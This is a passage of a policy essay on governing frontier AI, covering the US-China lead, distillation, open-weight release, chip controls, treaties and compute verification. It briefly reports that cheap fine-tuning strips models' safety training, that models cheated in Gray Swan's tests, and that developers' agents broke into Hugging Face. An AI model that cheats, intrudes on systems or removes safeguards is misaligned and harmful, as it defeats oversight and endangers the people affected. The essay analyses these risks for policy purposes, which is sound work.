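The more hopeful view is that careful developers will stay ahead and use their models to defend everyone. Their systems would find software flaws before attackers did, track down rogue agents and design vaccines. Anthropic tried this on a small scale when it gave others access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the argument to countries. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

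The two views make different assumptions:

| | One careless developer is enough | The leaders can protect everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The lead | Too short for defenders to prepare | Long enough to find weaknesses and fix them |
| Attack and defence | One attack can do damage that nobody can repair | Defenders can block or repair most attacks |
| Spread of methods | Dangerous abilities spread faster than alignment methods | Alignment methods spread at least as fast |

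The answer may differ from one threat to another. Scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. At that speed, a six-month lead would not have been enough against an engineered virus, although AI might shorten the work. Programmers can repair software much faster, but users also have to install the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Even a defender with a much better model would have been exposed until the update arrived.

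Alignment methods seem to be spreading unevenly. In Gray Swan's tests, the best open-weight model cheated only slightly more often than Claude Opus 5, but the worst cheated far more often.

This view also assumes that the leading developers are careful, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of them. So even a government that relies on the strongest developers for its defence needs rules for them, though it can worry less about other developers.

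### How long is the lead?

The best measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so these figures also give a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

| Measurement | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
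| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A different index of overall ability | 3.4 months |

Epoch AI compares its four-month average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* draws on 17 tests and finds a gap about twice as long on those whose questions are secret. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can look up. If so, the longer figure is closer to the truth.

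yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, asks how old the first closed model with the same score is. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know how long the open-weight developers would take to make up those nine points. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, expects them to remain in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

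All these comparisons use released models, and the American companies have stronger ones in-house. But an unreleased model protects nobody outside the company unless the company gives others access to it. An attacker may also not need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. Defenders who plan around a lead should therefore probably expect it to last months, and expect a year at most before a dangerous ability can no longer be withdrawn.

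#### The argument over distillation

Chinese developers may owe part of their position to distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to produce those answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competitors this way, but distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal.

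Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in July Chinese officials defended the use of US models to train Chinese ones as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw the practice as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

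This disagreement matters for enforcement because a company that depends on copying can't overtake the leader that way, and it slows down when the leader does. If the American official is right, strict American rules would shrink the lead less than they seem to, and American companies could lengthen it by detecting and blocking the accounts that do the copying. If distillation is a minor factor, neither is true. Nobody has published an estimate good enough to settle the disagreement.

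### After the download

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor it, correct it or switch it off, and a regulator can order the developer to do so. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anybody can copy them, and a regulator cannot get the copies back by issuing an order.

Anyone who downloads a model can also undo its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish describe training Meta's model a little further on examples of it obeying harmful requests. This cost less than $200, and afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in one test. So even if a developer applied a perfect alignment method and passed every inspection, a stranger could remove the model's limits the same week it was released.

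The law is hard to apply to people who alter a model that someone else developed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who alters a general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The police can still prosecute a person who commits a crime with the altered model, but only after the harm has happened.

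Enforcement therefore has to come mostly before release. A regulator could require developers to test the model after altering it as an attacker would, and to keep the parameters private if the altered version were too dangerous. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in 2025, when it trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking before deciding to release it. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. The model could still use such information when a question included it. This approach suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can repair software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

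Open release has safety benefits, though. Outsiders can look inside an open-weight model and repeat each other's tests without a company's permission, whereas METR needs permission from Anthropic. A hospital or a small software project can use one to search its own systems for flaws without sending them to another company or waiting for an invitation to a programme like Project Glasswing. Mistral's worry about a few companies deciding in private what is safe also applies to defence, since those companies would decide who gets protected.

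These benefits depend on people doing the work. Anybody could read the code of OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, yet the Heartbleed flaw was in it for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Programmers then replaced the faulty version, which nobody can do with a dangerous model that criminals have saved. It may be reasonable to allow open release of a model if defenders can handle altered versions of it, and to delay open release of the few models for which they can't. But an American or European delay would achieve little if a Chinese company released an equally capable model in the meantime.

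### Would strict rules hand the lead to someone worse?

This objection has already affected policy. In May 2026, President Trump dropped an executive order on AI he had been about to sign, in order to keep the US "lead" over China, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). Dario Amodei raised the same danger in September even as he announced a slowdown at Anthropic. Sam Altman responded to this kind of pressure in a post quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

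The objection is stronger the more a rule slows developers down. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind American developers and its speed doesn't change. If a rule slowed the Americans by 2%, their lead would last almost 17 years. It would last 16 months if the rule slowed them by a quarter, and eight months if it halved their speed. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject monitors, incident reports or inspections, but a much better reason to hesitate over a severe cap on research, like the one California's SB 27 might impose, unless China accepts something similar.

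#### Where could a company go?

A developer that dislikes its government's rules might threaten to leave, but moving from San Francisco to Dubai wouldn't change its duties under the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. The developer would have to give up its European customers to escape those duties. Companies do sometimes withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new image-capable Llama models out of Europe, but a large market can withstand the loss of a product better than a small one.

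Controlling access to its market gives a government less power over models that a company never sells. A developer could train and use its most dangerous model in a country without rules, and offer Europeans only less dangerous ones. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this gap is serious.

Controls on chips can partly fill this gap. Training frontier models requires advanced chips. American companies design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with Dutch machines. The United States already requires licences to export these chips to some countries, and it could make safety rules a condition of those licences. That would make it hard to build a large data centre outside the rules almost anywhere except China. A small company that rents computing power or builds on other companies' models can move more easily. For example, Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China,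 moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

American chips give Washington less power over China itself, because threatening to withhold them achieves little if China has already decided not to buy them. The H200 is the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence, and Bessent told CNBC that they had ordered few. South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* reports that Beijing in effect banned imports of a weaker chip, the H20, and kept blocking the H200 after Washington allowed its sale. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei chips.

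The shortage may still hold Chinese developers back. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. In November, the United States also moved to stop other countries from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies remotely, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). If this works, it lengthens the American lead and leaves more time for safety. But the move also gives Beijing another reason to become self-sufficient in chips, after which export controls would no longer constrain it.

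#### What China asks of its own developers

China had binding rules for chatbots before America had any law on frontier models, though people who raise this objection usually assume that Chinese companies do as they like. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical standard from 2024, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers should be acceptable, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. In form, these rules are closer to a system of approval before release than anything in SB 53.

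China's rules mainly cover what a model tells the public, and their list of risks begins with political content. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to people in mainland China, including internal prototypes and services offered only abroad. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding.

Chinese researchers take the largest risks seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic found its results similar to his company's. The Chinese government can evidently impose a precaution on Chinese developers, but it has no rule about catastrophes, and perhaps no reason to adopt one before the United States does.

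### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the United States and China made some progress in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, at their summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for these warnings and to hold another exchange in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

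Neither the United States nor China has agreed to restrain its developers. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within a week of the summit (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Bessent nevertheless said in November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in China's official account.

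They did agree that a human should always be involved in major military decisions, but that doesn't cover how companies train models. Public statements about the warning channel don't specify who will staff it or what will happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A channel could still have helped if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry in July and Beijing had taken the breach for an American attack.

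*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple model of when two countries could agree on more. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. In an invented example, the country that gets AGI first receives 100 and the other 40. If only one country speeds up, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 80%. AGI built in a hurry harms both countries equally.

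| | Harm of 20 to each | Harm of 30 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 70 each | 70 each |
| One speeds up | 72 for it, 36 for the other | 64 for it, 28 for the other |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 40 each |

If the harm is 20, each country does better by speeding up no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 70. If the harm is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. They could still race out of mistrust, but an agreement would now hold without enforcement. Evidence about the danger can therefore help a treaty more than goodwill between presidents can, provided both governments see and believe it.

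A leader could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. Paying the lagging country instead would fail, because it would foresee that a leader far enough ahead would stop paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the lagging country close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

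They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that forswear nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. Nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. But some critics think the help spread weapons technology, and it is even harder to separate civilian advances in AI from military ones. The Carnegie Endowment wants the US to reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the dialogue to an exchange between technical experts on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. That is achievable, but companies would still be under pressure to race.

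The United Nations has a wider membership and less power. All 193 member states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On 23 November, four days after Trump's speech in Shenzhen, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call, can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

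### Checking a treaty through its chips

A treaty that limited frontier training would need a way to detect violations, and large data centres are hard to hide. An H200 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. They would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much power as 30,000 American homes use. Satellites and electricity records could reveal such a site. A run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would need only a tenth as many chips, which might fit in an ordinary warehouse.

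Finding a data centre doesn't tell an inspector what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out:

1. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors repeat short stretches of it and check that they arrive at the same fingerprints.

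Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a cheat used 1% of a country's registered chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

Much of this remains unproven. The owner of a chip can take it apart, and nobody has shown that a fingerprinting device would survive tampering by a government laboratory. Millions of chips already in use don't have one. China makes its own chips and smugglers bring in others, so a register might miss the ones that matter. A developer could split a training run among many small sites. Repeating part of a run exposes the developer's methods, which neither country will want the other to see, so inspectors would need computers that both sides trust. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model will need fewer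 chips, and the treaty will have to lower its threshold until it covers more computers than anyone can count.

Even a perfect system of this kind would measure how much computing a developer had used, not whether it had applied an alignment method. So it would be better for enforcing a limit on capability, such as the one in *AI 2040*, than a duty to align every model. To check compliance with that duty, American inspectors would have to read DeepSeek's logs and Chinese inspectors would have to read OpenAI's, and neither government has publicly offered to allow this.
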